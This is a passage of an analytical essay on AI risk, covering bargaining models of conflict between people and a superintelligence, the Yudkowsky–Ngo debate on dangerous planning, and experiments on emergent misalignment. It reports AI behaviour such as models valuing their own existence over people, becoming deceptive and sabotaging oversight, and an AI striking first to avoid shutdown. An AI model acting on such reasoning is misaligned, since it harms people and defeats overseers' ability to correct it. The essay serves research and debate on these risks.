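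The parties may also be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, attacking first is worth $55, and no division of $100 gives both sides that much. At 65% it is worth $45, so a peaceful division is possible. Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes war alone, but thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle.

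Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargains break down, a situation that may be the closest match to fast-improving AI. Suppose people could win a conflict with an AI today but probably not in two years. The AI could promise them a generous share forever, but once it was stronger it would have little reason to keep the promise. So people would have a reason to shut it down now, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act first.

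### Trading with an agent that nobody can punish

Thompson then drops the assumption that a government can punish the AI. In the first of three extensions to his model, several equally strong superintelligences each control a territory, and people can move some of their zinc production between territories. If the local AI takes everything, people leave and it collects less in later years, so it may prefer to skim, taking little enough that they stay.

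Let S be the payoff from taking everything once, s the smaller payoff in each later year, and T the yearly payoff from skimming. If δ is the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's, the AI skims when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

*Illustration 5 (invented numbers).* Taking everything yields 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards, while skimming yields 40 every year. The AI skims if δ is at least 60/90, meaning it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

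In the second extension, a single AI dominates and nobody can leave. The same inequality applies, but now because people who lose everything have no incentive to keep producing. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. It might commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage them to produce more. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, though he expects a rational slave-owner to provide food, healthcare and education if doing so increases output.

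In the third extension, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance, which it will do if it is patient enough. For example, if trade is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 8, a delayed payoff must be worth at least 80% of an immediate one. If it is less patient than that, it leaves people alone at subsistence level. Thompson adapted the idea from a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

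He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that is short-sighted and that people can neither credibly punish nor escape. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because it could back itself up and live indefinitely. He therefore warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

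The model is a good reply to the claim that a powerful AI with bad goals must destroy us, but it gives premise 3 much less support. With rivals or a monopolist, the AI never trades, because its payoffs always make stealing in moderation better than paying. People survive in these cases, but the AI keeps taking part of what they produce and they have no say in it, which is far from the harmless conduct expected under the argument from geniuses.

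### Whether people would have anything to sell

All of Thompson's extensions that involve taking from people assume that the AI gets less after it has ruined them. That assumption might be false if the AI could run the mines with its own machines. Suppose that in Illustration 5 the machines would yield 45 a year after the AI had taken everything. Skimming yields only 40 a year, so the AI would do better to take everything, no matter how patient it was. A more patient AI would even be more willing to wait the years needed to build the machines.

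Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because they differ in what they give up to do each task. A superintelligence might mine zinc faster than people but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering. It would then gain more by leaving the mining to people.

*Illustration 6 (invented numbers).* In an hour, an AI can produce 100 kg of zinc or 100 engineering designs, so it gives up one design for each kilogram it produces. A person can produce 1 kg of zinc or a hundredth of a design in that time, so the person gives up only a hundredth of a design per kilogram. Both gain if the AI trades, say, half a design for each kilogram of the person's zinc.

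Suppose that anyone can run another copy of the AI for 50 cents an hour. The copy produces 100 kg of zinc in that hour, so a kilogram costs half a cent, and nobody will pay the person more than that for an hour's work. The person still has a comparative advantage in zinc but can't earn enough to buy food. The principle of comparative advantage shows that some trade would benefit both sides if the AI's time were scarce. It doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on, or show that the AI would gain more by trading with people than by taking their land and using it for something else.

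Critics often cite animals as counterexamples. People don't trade with ants, and they stopped using most horses once engines became cheaper. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Barnett replies that people, unlike animals, can talk to AIs and make contracts with them. This explains why people don't trade with ants, but it is a weaker answer to the horse example, because horses would have had trouble competing with tractors even if they could have made contracts.

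Barnett gives other reasons to expect people to have an income. Laws might limit how many AIs anyone can create, which would keep labour scarce. Some buyers might want things made by humans, as people now buy Amish crafts, and in an enormous economy a tiny share of spending could support high wages. Above all, people would start with most of the world's capital and could live on the returns, as pensioners do.

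Another critic argues that this last suggestion makes theft more tempting. Today much of a country's wealth lies in the skills of its people, which an invader can't easily take. The United States gains more from trading with Mexicans than it would from conquering them. If machines did nearly all the work, the valuable things would be land, minerals and equipment, and a conqueror could take those and do without the people.

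Barnett replies that AIs would want secure property too. Each generation of AIs will become obsolete, so an AI that helped to rob the old and unproductive might be robbed next. He also doubts that AIs would unite against humans, since they would vary greatly in ability and might more naturally divide along other lines, such as workers against owners. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that stealing from people would make other owners feel unsafe. In the 1830s the United States expelled the Cherokee from land that treaties had guaranteed them, despite a Supreme Court ruling in their favour, and the settlers' own property rights remained secure.

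### Who would enforce the law

The disagreement depends mostly on whether a superintelligence would need anything that people produce, and whether anyone could punish it. If it needed people and feared punishment, it would probably trade. If it feared punishment but had no use for human labour, people might still be able to live off their property. If it neither needed people nor feared punishment, it would have little economic reason to spare them if they were in its way.

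Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want people's resources. It would have no reason to steal, but its projects might do terrible damage as a side effect, and he suggests that people could pay it to stop. However, they might not have anything to offer an agent that needs nothing from them, or any way to hold it to the agreement.

Barnett expects other AIs to enforce laws descended from ours. *Against Coercion* (2026) also relies on other AIs for enforcement. It proposes giving a superintelligence legal ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computers it needs, on the grounds that the main motive for a takeover is people's ability to switch it off. The paper raises the worry that an AI might use these rights to prepare a takeover quietly, and answers that people and the other AIs would share an interest in stopping it. The other AIs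 would share that interest if they expected to lose by the takeover, but if the AI planning it could offer them a better deal than people could, they would have a reason to join it.

A right not to be switched off would also remove the heaviest punishment available. In Illustration 4, reducing P from 50 to 10 raises the chance of punishment needed to deter theft from 25% to 50%. Lawful gains would have to double, from 10 to 20, to bring that chance back to 25%. The right might increase them that much, since an AI that people could switch off at any moment can't count on enjoying what it earns. But people would give up the punishment at once and find out only later whether the AI valued its lawful earnings enough.

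## Whether powerful planning is dangerous whatever the planner wants

In the arguments so far, the danger comes from what an agent wants. Bostrom worries about an AI with strange final goals, and Thompson's superintelligence steals zinc only when stealing serves its goal better than trade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed a different danger in two online conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. He argued that any process good enough to find plans for very hard tasks is dangerous, because many of the plans that would work also do a great deal of harm. If he is right, premise 1 is little reassurance, because even if intelligence brings no goals with it, great skill at reaching results would be dangerous with almost any goal, including one that people had chosen with good intentions.

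Yudkowsky put this most directly on 8 September, when he told Ngo that the danger lies in "the search itself", once it is powerful enough, and not in the details of how a planner works. By search he means considering possible actions, predicting the result of each, and picking one whose result scores well. A chess program does this with moves, and people do it less thoroughly when they plan a wedding. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of this his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's particular doubts, but it is still the most direct case that ability is dangerous in itself.

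### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky uses an imaginary device called an outcome pump to keep the planner's psychology out of the discussion. You specify a result, and the pump resets time again and again until events happen to produce it. In the 2007 essay that introduced the device, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the pump to put her a long way from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building, which satisfies your request. The pump has no mind and bears her no ill will. It only selects a course of events that ends in the result you specified.

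The idea came from a time-travel story that Yudkowsky never published. Everything in the story had to be consistent with the traveller making his trip, but the people who built the time machine would have stopped him. Events therefore unfolded so that the builders died, although no character had planned to kill them.

A superintelligence would be weaker than an outcome pump. The pump could win a lottery whose numbers came from random physical events, while a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. But Yudkowsky considers the pump a good guide to the plans a superintelligence would find. If people can think of a way for the pump to get more paperclips, a much better planner would find that way or a better one.

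The usual explanation for why plans that work would be harmful is that hard tasks go better with more resources and less interference, which is instrumental convergence applied to plans. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave the example of a planner that has to send a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. A good planner would look for anything that might let fog in, such as an open window. It would also notice a person about to fill the room with fog, and could have a reason to get that person out of the way even with no ill will toward anyone.

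*Illustration 7 (invented numbers).* A planner has 1,000 candidate plans for developing a drug. Ten (1%) are harmful because they involve taking over other people's computers. The planner scores plans only by how soon the drug would be ready. Extra computing power speeds up the work, so five of the ten harmful plans score above 90, compared with only five of the 990 harmless ones.

Chance of harm if the planner picks any plan at random: 10/1,000 = 1%

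Chance of harm if it picks at random from the ten best: 5/10 = 50%

Selecting for success has made harm 50 times as likely, even though the goal is good and the planner is indifferent to the people who own the computers. A less able planner would be safer. If it could think of only 20 of the 1,000 plans, chosen at random, there would be an 82% chance that none was harmful.

The result depends on the assumption that taking computers raises a plan's score. If it made no difference, harmful plans would be no more common among the ten best than anywhere else, and nine times out of ten the top ten would include none. Nobody knows the proportions for real tasks. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made a much stronger claim in 2023, which Alex Turner quotes in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with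 shorter plans more likely, and keeping it only if it would achieve something as hard as running a fast computer copy of a human brain. He thinks carrying out such a plan would almost certainly kill everyone. This is an intuition about plans that no one has been able to sample.

### Plans that people carry out

Ngo asked about an AI that only writes plans and leaves people to carry them out, which sounds safer because people can refuse. Yudkowsky questioned what difference the people make. If a superintelligence designs a tiny machine that a laboratory can build from DNA, either the AI or a scientist could email the DNA sequence to the laboratory. The result is the same if the scientist doesn't understand what the DNA will do.

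Ngo then suggested a system that plans only for hypothetical situations, reasoning about consequences without trying to bring any about. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would reliably produce it. Somebody could also describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, then carry out its plans with one more line of code. Ngo hoped that such a planner might spend 99% of its effort on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be fatal if the system was clever enough to design those tiny machines.

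Yudkowsky accepts that some plans are safe. He pointed out that he could write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is a harmless but useless plan. He worries about plans that take so much skill to find that people could not have found them on their own, and so may not be able to judge them.

But people can often check work they couldn't have done. In a later conversation, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that a written plan could cause extinction only if it was too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it was leading. Leaving the execution to people would therefore make AI safe up to some higher level of ability. This is a good reply for the first systems that are somewhat better than people, but Yudkowsky was thinking of plans with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no one could check.

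Checking can also take too long. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, one participant said it hardly matters how rare good plans are, because anyone who can recognise one can automate the search. Another calculated that if one plan in 100 million is good and each takes ten hours to assess, finding a good one would take about 100,000 years. The first participant answered that people can improve plans gradually. In one experiment, people taught a simulated robot to backflip by repeatedly choosing which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. Gradual improvement works when failed attempts do no damage and a better attempt looks better. It would work less well for the drug plans in Illustration 7 if the reviewers could see how soon the drug would be ready but not where the computers came from.

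Long projects are also hard to plan fully in advance. A cancer researcher chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last, so a complete plan would have to cover every possible series of results. A plan short enough to read would probably tell people to keep asking a capable AI what to do next, and they would then be following an agent's instructions.

### Behaving as if one wants something

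Soares turned this into a general claim about agents in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

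Long, hard tasks rarely go to plan. A bridge builder has to finish the bridge despite late steel and bad weather. Soares defines wanting as the sort of persistence that such tasks require, so he considers it close to a contradiction to imagine AI succeeding at them without also coming to want more things. He admits that the point is "almost tautological".

The definition doesn't settle what the system will want. Soares thinks that an AI good enough at answering hard questions would probably have goals of its own, and that answering questions would probably not be the main one. One critic replied that you can ask a language model how to achieve X despite some obstacle, get a good answer, and ask again when the next obstacle appears, without the model ever wanting X. A defender of Soares said that we should then consider the model together with the software that keeps asking it questions and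 carries out its answers, a combination that does persist until it gets X.

This is true, but X may be just what the user asked for. Another critic predicted that AI would write whole novels, including foreshadowing, without acquiring goals that carried over from one situation to the next. Customers pay for persistence at an assigned task. It becomes dangerous in the way Yudkowsky describes if the system also treats its users' objections as obstacles to get around, and we can't tell from Soares's definition how often that will happen.

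### Understanding without agency

Ngo's main reply was that an AI could understand the world far better than people do while having much less agency. He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large ambitions and being able to pursue them over long periods. He thought humans evolved so much agency because our ancestors constantly had to survive and compete, and because they passed on so little knowledge in their genes that every child had to learn nearly everything again. Training a network to do mathematics or answer questions rewards it much less for seeking power. Ngo's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning but became incoherent if it ran for long.

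Ngo's argument resembles LeCun's about evolution but is more cautious. Ngo agreed that people would find it very hard to control an AI of unlimited ability. He hoped that the first systems to surpass us would be better at science than at taking over, and could help researchers make their successors safe.

Yudkowsky answered that the skills are less separate than they look. Natural selection favoured people who could chip flint axes and outwit their neighbours. The same sort of brain can build a nuclear power station, though that ability was never selected for. Similarly, an AI that has only learned to drive red cars could drive a blue one almost at once. He thought GPT-3 lacked agency because it relied on a huge number of shallow, memorised patterns, and that this would limit it in other ways too.

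Ngo was right that language models could become much better at reasoning without first learning to survive in the world. But the models did not stay low in agency, because developers then trained them to operate computers and finish long jobs. Ngo had also said he would be much less optimistic if models could learn to reason only by practising tasks in complicated environments. Today's models fall in between, since they get much of their ability from text and add to it through practice with rewards. A system with great understanding and little agency may still be possible, but a company that built one would give up a good deal of business.

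### Which planners training produces

Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on why AI might seek power, objects to a different step. He distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence is about what most *goals* would give an AI reason to do, whereas Bensinger claims that most *plans* that would achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls this second idea success-conditioned convergence, and he denies that it is a fact about the world alone.

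His reason is that plans come from a trained system rather than a random draw, and the plan that system chooses depends on what it looks for and what it refuses to do. An AI that hates lying will choose different plans from one that hates people. Even Bensinger's rule that shorter plans are more likely assumes something about how the planner works.

The world does limit the options. Turner imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. If he has only a minute, he can't eat both, whatever his character, but his character determines which door he takes. Similarly, the world determines the "alignment tax", which is how much less likely a planner is to succeed if it sticks to safe plans. If the best harmful plan in Illustration 7 scores 98 and the best harmless one scores 96, a planner that refuses to do harm loses only two points.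 If the best harmless plan scores 60, it loses 38. The facts about drug development determine the size of that loss, but whether the planner accepts it depends on the planner.

For some tasks, such as Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, no plan is safe, and the danger comes from the task itself. When safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes entirely from the planner. Most useful tasks are somewhere in between. Turner doesn't claim that AI will be safe, and he accepts that training a system very hard for success might by default produce one that picks dangerous plans.

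One commenter answered him with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will find the gas almost evenly divided, because so few arrangements of the particles have more than 55% of them on one side. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door very fast could divide the gas unevenly, but nobody needs to study an ordinary person's character to predict that they can't. Similarly, if most successful plans are deadly, it might be possible to predict what an AI will do without knowing much about it. The commenter accepted that the analogy might not hold for AI.

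Developers penalise their systems for choosing harmful plans, which weakens the comparison and makes developers more like someone with a crude version of the tracking device. Yudkowsky has a reason to expect the device to stay crude. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so training tends to correct the belief. But if a bad goal leads to the same behaviour as a good one throughout training, there is no error to correct. The AI might then remain capable in new situations but stop behaving well.

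Another commenter saw no reason for this asymmetry. If developers reward good answers while they can still judge them, an AI might learn to be good in general, just as it learns to be competent. The reply was that almost any complicated reward encourages competence, but very few reward exactly the behaviour people want. For example, a reviewer who sometimes approves a convincing lie rewards skill at lying. This seems a good reason to expect some bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that an AI will choose plans without regard to harm.

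### One goal or many

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* criticises arguments of this kind more broadly. He thinks people who consider disaster inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In particular, he says they assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with complete consistency. Researchers at his company have found that its models are much more complicated psychologically, with something more like a range of personas. He still considers power-seeking a real risk.

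*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly objects that people don't maximise any single quantity and that a truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible. Language models also learn from texts that express many different values. Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence support the same objection.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that his argument doesn't require an AI with a single lasting goal. The outcome pump has no lasting goal, and it does its damage while serving one request. An AI with a rich personality might still choose a harmful plan if given a hard enough task. But its personality could include a dislike of harming people, which the pump lacks. Amodei's point therefore counts against the pump as a model of real AI, even if it doesn't show that this dislike would be strong enough to stop the AI from choosing a harmful plan.

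One of Amodei's critics argued that seeking power is a winning strategy in markets, biology and computer security, and that AI would be no exception. If one developer built a capable system that didn't seek power, another could build a stronger one that did. This may be true, and it would be a serious problem. But the danger would come from what the most reckless developer chose to build, not from capability alone.

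Yudkowsky also expects human-style inconsistency to fade as ability rises. He told Ngo that it already begins to fade at the level of Einstein and von Neumann, noting that von Neumann helped develop the theory of rational choice. A reader of the conversation disagreed. Von Neumann was terrified of dying, but he overate throughout his life and reportedly wrecked his car about once a year. He is only one case, but he understood consistent choice about as well as anyone and still didn't practice it.

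### Trained habits

A capable AI might also stay on its task out of something like habit. One of Amodei's defenders gave the example of an AI asked to write a program. In theory, taking over the world first would improve its chance of finishing, but if training has shaped it to respond to such requests by thinking about code, it won't spend any time on world domination. In Illustration 7, a system like this might never list the plans that involve other people's computers, so it would have no reason to choose one.

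People often work this way. According to research on expertise, novices in established fields try to calculate the consequences of each step, while experts usually see the right move at once. Ngo had suggested that an AI might similarly come to value obedience about as strongly as people value survival if developers rewarded it across many examples. This wouldn't guarantee obedience, since people do sometimes risk their lives, but Ngo called it "a pretty good starting point".

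Yudkowsky doubted that habits and rules could replace planning on hard tasks. In a complicated world, even a simple goal requires different actions in a huge number of situations, and a rulebook covering them all would be far too long to use. If rules worked as well as pursuing a goal, he remarked, bureaucracies would be much more efficient. He also thought that training for obedience might produce something that resembled obedience only in the training situations. A critic of the comparison with experts argued that in highly competitive fields, habits are enough for ordinary success but not exceptional success.

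The two sides may be describing different kinds of work. One group of researchers suggests that a system learns to imitate when feedback on its actions is quick and clear, and learns to plan and seek power when feedback is slow and uncertain. If so, habits would protect us quite well when an AI fixes a small bug and less well when it runs a company for a year. But a planner can also have habits. A surgeon, for example, would never consider taking a kidney without consent. Experimenters can measure how well these habits hold in AI by giving models tasks in which breaking a rule would help.

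### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a useful test because it requires hard thinking but need not involve acting on the world. In 2021, Ngo predicted that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky did not rule this out. He thought a shallow system with enormous search power might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. He was more worried about an AI that understood mathematics as deeply as people do, because human mathematicians constantly pursue goals, such as proving one result in order to prove another.

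AI has since solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, including the quantum computing conjecture that an Anthropic system proved. Such successes support Ngo and count against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's argument, that any sufficiently powerful search would be dangerous whatever it was searching for.

Ngo made a similar point in a later discussion, where somebody had argued that most plans for curing cancer would be dangerous. He asked what would happen to the argument if you replaced "cure cancer" with winning at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet chess programs are harmless. One participant answered that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the world.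 Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and starting a company is neither easy nor isolated. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

Illustration 7 suggests why isolation matters so much. In that example, taking over computers raised the score, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and no move gets it more computers. Proofs have the further advantage that software can check every step, so nobody has to trust the author or predict what will happen when people use the result. Yudkowsky accepted a similar ranking. He thought it was more dangerous for an AI to analyse data it had played no part in collecting than to do mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than to design experiments, which requires planning actions for their effects on the world.

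Isolation depends on the system and its connections as well as on the subject. An ordinary chess program can't represent anything beyond the board, but a general AI that wanted to be the best chess player in the world could think of buying more computers or sabotaging its rivals. More computing power also speeds up a long search for a proof, so a general model with internet access that is working on a conjecture has as much to gain from other people's computers as the drug planner has.

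Developers could try to keep a theorem-prover ignorant of the world and connect it only to a proof checker. Yudkowsky objects that very limited systems can't do what he thinks the world needs, which is to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. He told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock". Most people want less from AI than that, and a safe machine that proved theorems would be worth having. But most of the work companies want AI to do involves customers, money or laboratories, and a system can't do that work without knowing about them.

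## Experiments on whether more capable AI models behave worse

Researchers can copy an AI model, train the copies differently and put them all through the same test. This is something like raising Einstein a second time with a different conscience to see what he would have done, which nobody could do.

An ideal experiment on the argument from geniuses would test ability and goals separately. Researchers would make a model more capable without changing its goals, and measure how much harm it did before and after. An increase would suggest that ability is dangerous in itself. In a separate test, they would change the model's goals but not its ability. If it then did more harm, that would show how easily good conduct can disappear.

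No study has managed to hold models' goals exactly fixed or to vary only their capability. Nobody can read a model's goals directly, so researchers infer them from its behaviour, which is also what they want to predict. When a company builds a more capable model, it changes the training in many ways at once, including the parts meant to make the model behave well.

### Bad conduct without a loss of ability

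The best-known experiment that comes close to changing only a model's goals began by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, an assistant answered a request for computer code with code that contained security holes, and didn't mention them. The retrained model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Its answers included dangerous advice for people who wanted ordinary help, and arguments for getting rid of humans.

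The researchers also trained two comparison groups. Copies trained on secure code did not start behaving badly. Neither, as far as the researchers could tell at the time, did copies trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Security holes in the code therefore did not seem to be enough to cause the bad behavior, which apparently depended on the assistant tricking someone.

The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on the 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. People usually quote a figure of 20%, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this came from eight questions the team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour.

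Even 20% would mean little if the training had simply broken the model. Costa and Vicente (2026) checked this with four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 (least aligned) to 100 (most aligned).

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
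| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

On 228 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, none of the models trained on insecure code did detectably worse than the original. This is about as close as anyone has come to changing a model's behavior without changing its ability. But 228 questions may be too few to detect a loss of a few percentage points (two of the models dropped by about 2.3), and MMLU measures knowledge more than planning. Training on secure code also lowered the alignment scores of both Qwen models, so retraining itself caused some of the damage in those models.

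The result fits premise 1, since models with the same knowledge behaved very differently. But it weakens the hope that knowledge will keep a model decent. Aaronson expected that separating great ability from good goals would normally take some effort. In this experiment, the researchers did it unintentionally by training a model on a few thousand examples of bad code.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong advice also produced the effect, even though this method gives the model no bad answers to copy. Models trained this way sometimes referred in their reasoning to another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.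 Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a pattern of activity that they linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. In a more realistic test, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, but they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that bad training brings out an evil character. For each of 822 test questions, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how far the question was from the training examples. After training, questions closer to the examples tended to draw more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evil always fell as distance rose. When they merely told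 a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance from advice to code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

The grading in that study was rough, since the AI judge's scores correlated only about 0.6 with a human's. But if Li and colleagues are right, the training taught the model a bad habit that spread to similar situations, rather than a new goal that it pursues everywhere. These experiments therefore show more clearly that training changed how the models behave than that it changed their goals.

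Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments bear more directly on ability. They repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and only two of the 12 began behaving badly in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the damage from insecure code was 0.67. With reckless medical advice as the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

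Larger models are usually more capable, so ability may make a model more prone to generalize broadly from narrow bad examples. Ability would then make harm more likely, but only once something has gone wrong in training. The evidence is thin because most of the correlation for code comes from a few very large models, and an earlier study of models up to 32 billion parameters found a slight trend in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance.

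Developers can also often avoid the problem by stopping the training early. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused it, Schreiber and Goldstein could do this and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task, while seeing no wider misbehaviour. This didn't work for training on reckless medical advice, perhaps because such advice is already so close to the harm that the test measured.

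Misalignment looked easy to repair at first, when Wang and colleagues got a misaligned GPT-4o to behave again by training it on 200 harmless examples. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that bad behaviour could persist even after 10,000. Their models answered ordinary questions well, then misbehaved if the prompt asked for the answer in the form of computer code, as the training examples had. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and harmless chat the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time with the coding format. The comparison model, trained on insecure code for teaching, had looked fine in 2025 but also misbehaved when the question mentioned an educational purpose. A low misalignment score on a standard test may therefore mean only that the test didn't resemble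 the bad training examples.

All these percentages depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reported rates of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous sports advice, but these don't measure the same thing as the 20% or 6% from 2025 and shouldn't be compared with them directly. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 sets of data and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, with 3,202 test items. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused it. But models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how dangerous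 a model is.

### What kind of mistakes abler models make

Researchers often study ability by comparing small and large models from one family, or by looking at what happens when a model thinks for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did both in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out what kind of mistakes more capable models make. An AI that fails the same way every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that fails differently every time is probably not pursuing any particular goal. Yudkowsky expects such inconsistency to fade as models become more capable.

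They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around that average when the model repeats the same task.

*Illustration 8 (invented numbers).* An AI orders paper for an office that needs 100 boxes. Model A orders 110 every time. Its bias is 10 and its variance is zero, so its error is 10² + 0 = 100. Model B orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average order is 100, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 100, which makes its error 0² + 100 = 100. Model A acts like a system whose goal is 110 boxes, while Model B is unreliable.

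Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. Because it is a share, it can rise even when the total error falls. For example, a Model C that orders either 98 or 106 boxes, with equal probability, has a bias of 2 and a variance of 16. Its error is 2² + 16 = 20, a fifth of Model A's, but its incoherence is 16/20 = 0.8.

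The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might be because hard problems take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly less incoherent for every model except Sonnet 4.

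The effect of size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate. As size increased, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

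Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, this weakens Yudkowsky's picture of a planner that becomes more single-minded as it improves. But industrial accidents can kill many people, and a more capable system can usually do more damage. The study's tasks also had right answers, and the researchers see little sign that training had taught the models to aim for wrong ones. They accept that when training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as the other errors shrink. The study doesn't test this case, which is the one that worries Russell. Its size comparison also stops at 32 billion parameters, well below the size at which insecure code began to cause consistent trouble.

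Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model that prefers the parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a piano, and the piano to the parrot has no consistent ranking. Choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively. Some of their consistent preferences were unpleasant, including cases where a model valued its own existence above people's well-being.

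The two studies are compatible because a model can have consistent preferences and still fail at long tasks through random errors. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and combined repeated answers to the same pair with the order swapped, which averages out much of the randomness. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging over attempts removes variance in their tests too. Within a long task, nothing averages out the errors. If a model errs at random in 1% of its steps, it will answer a one-step question in its usual way 99% of the time, but it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

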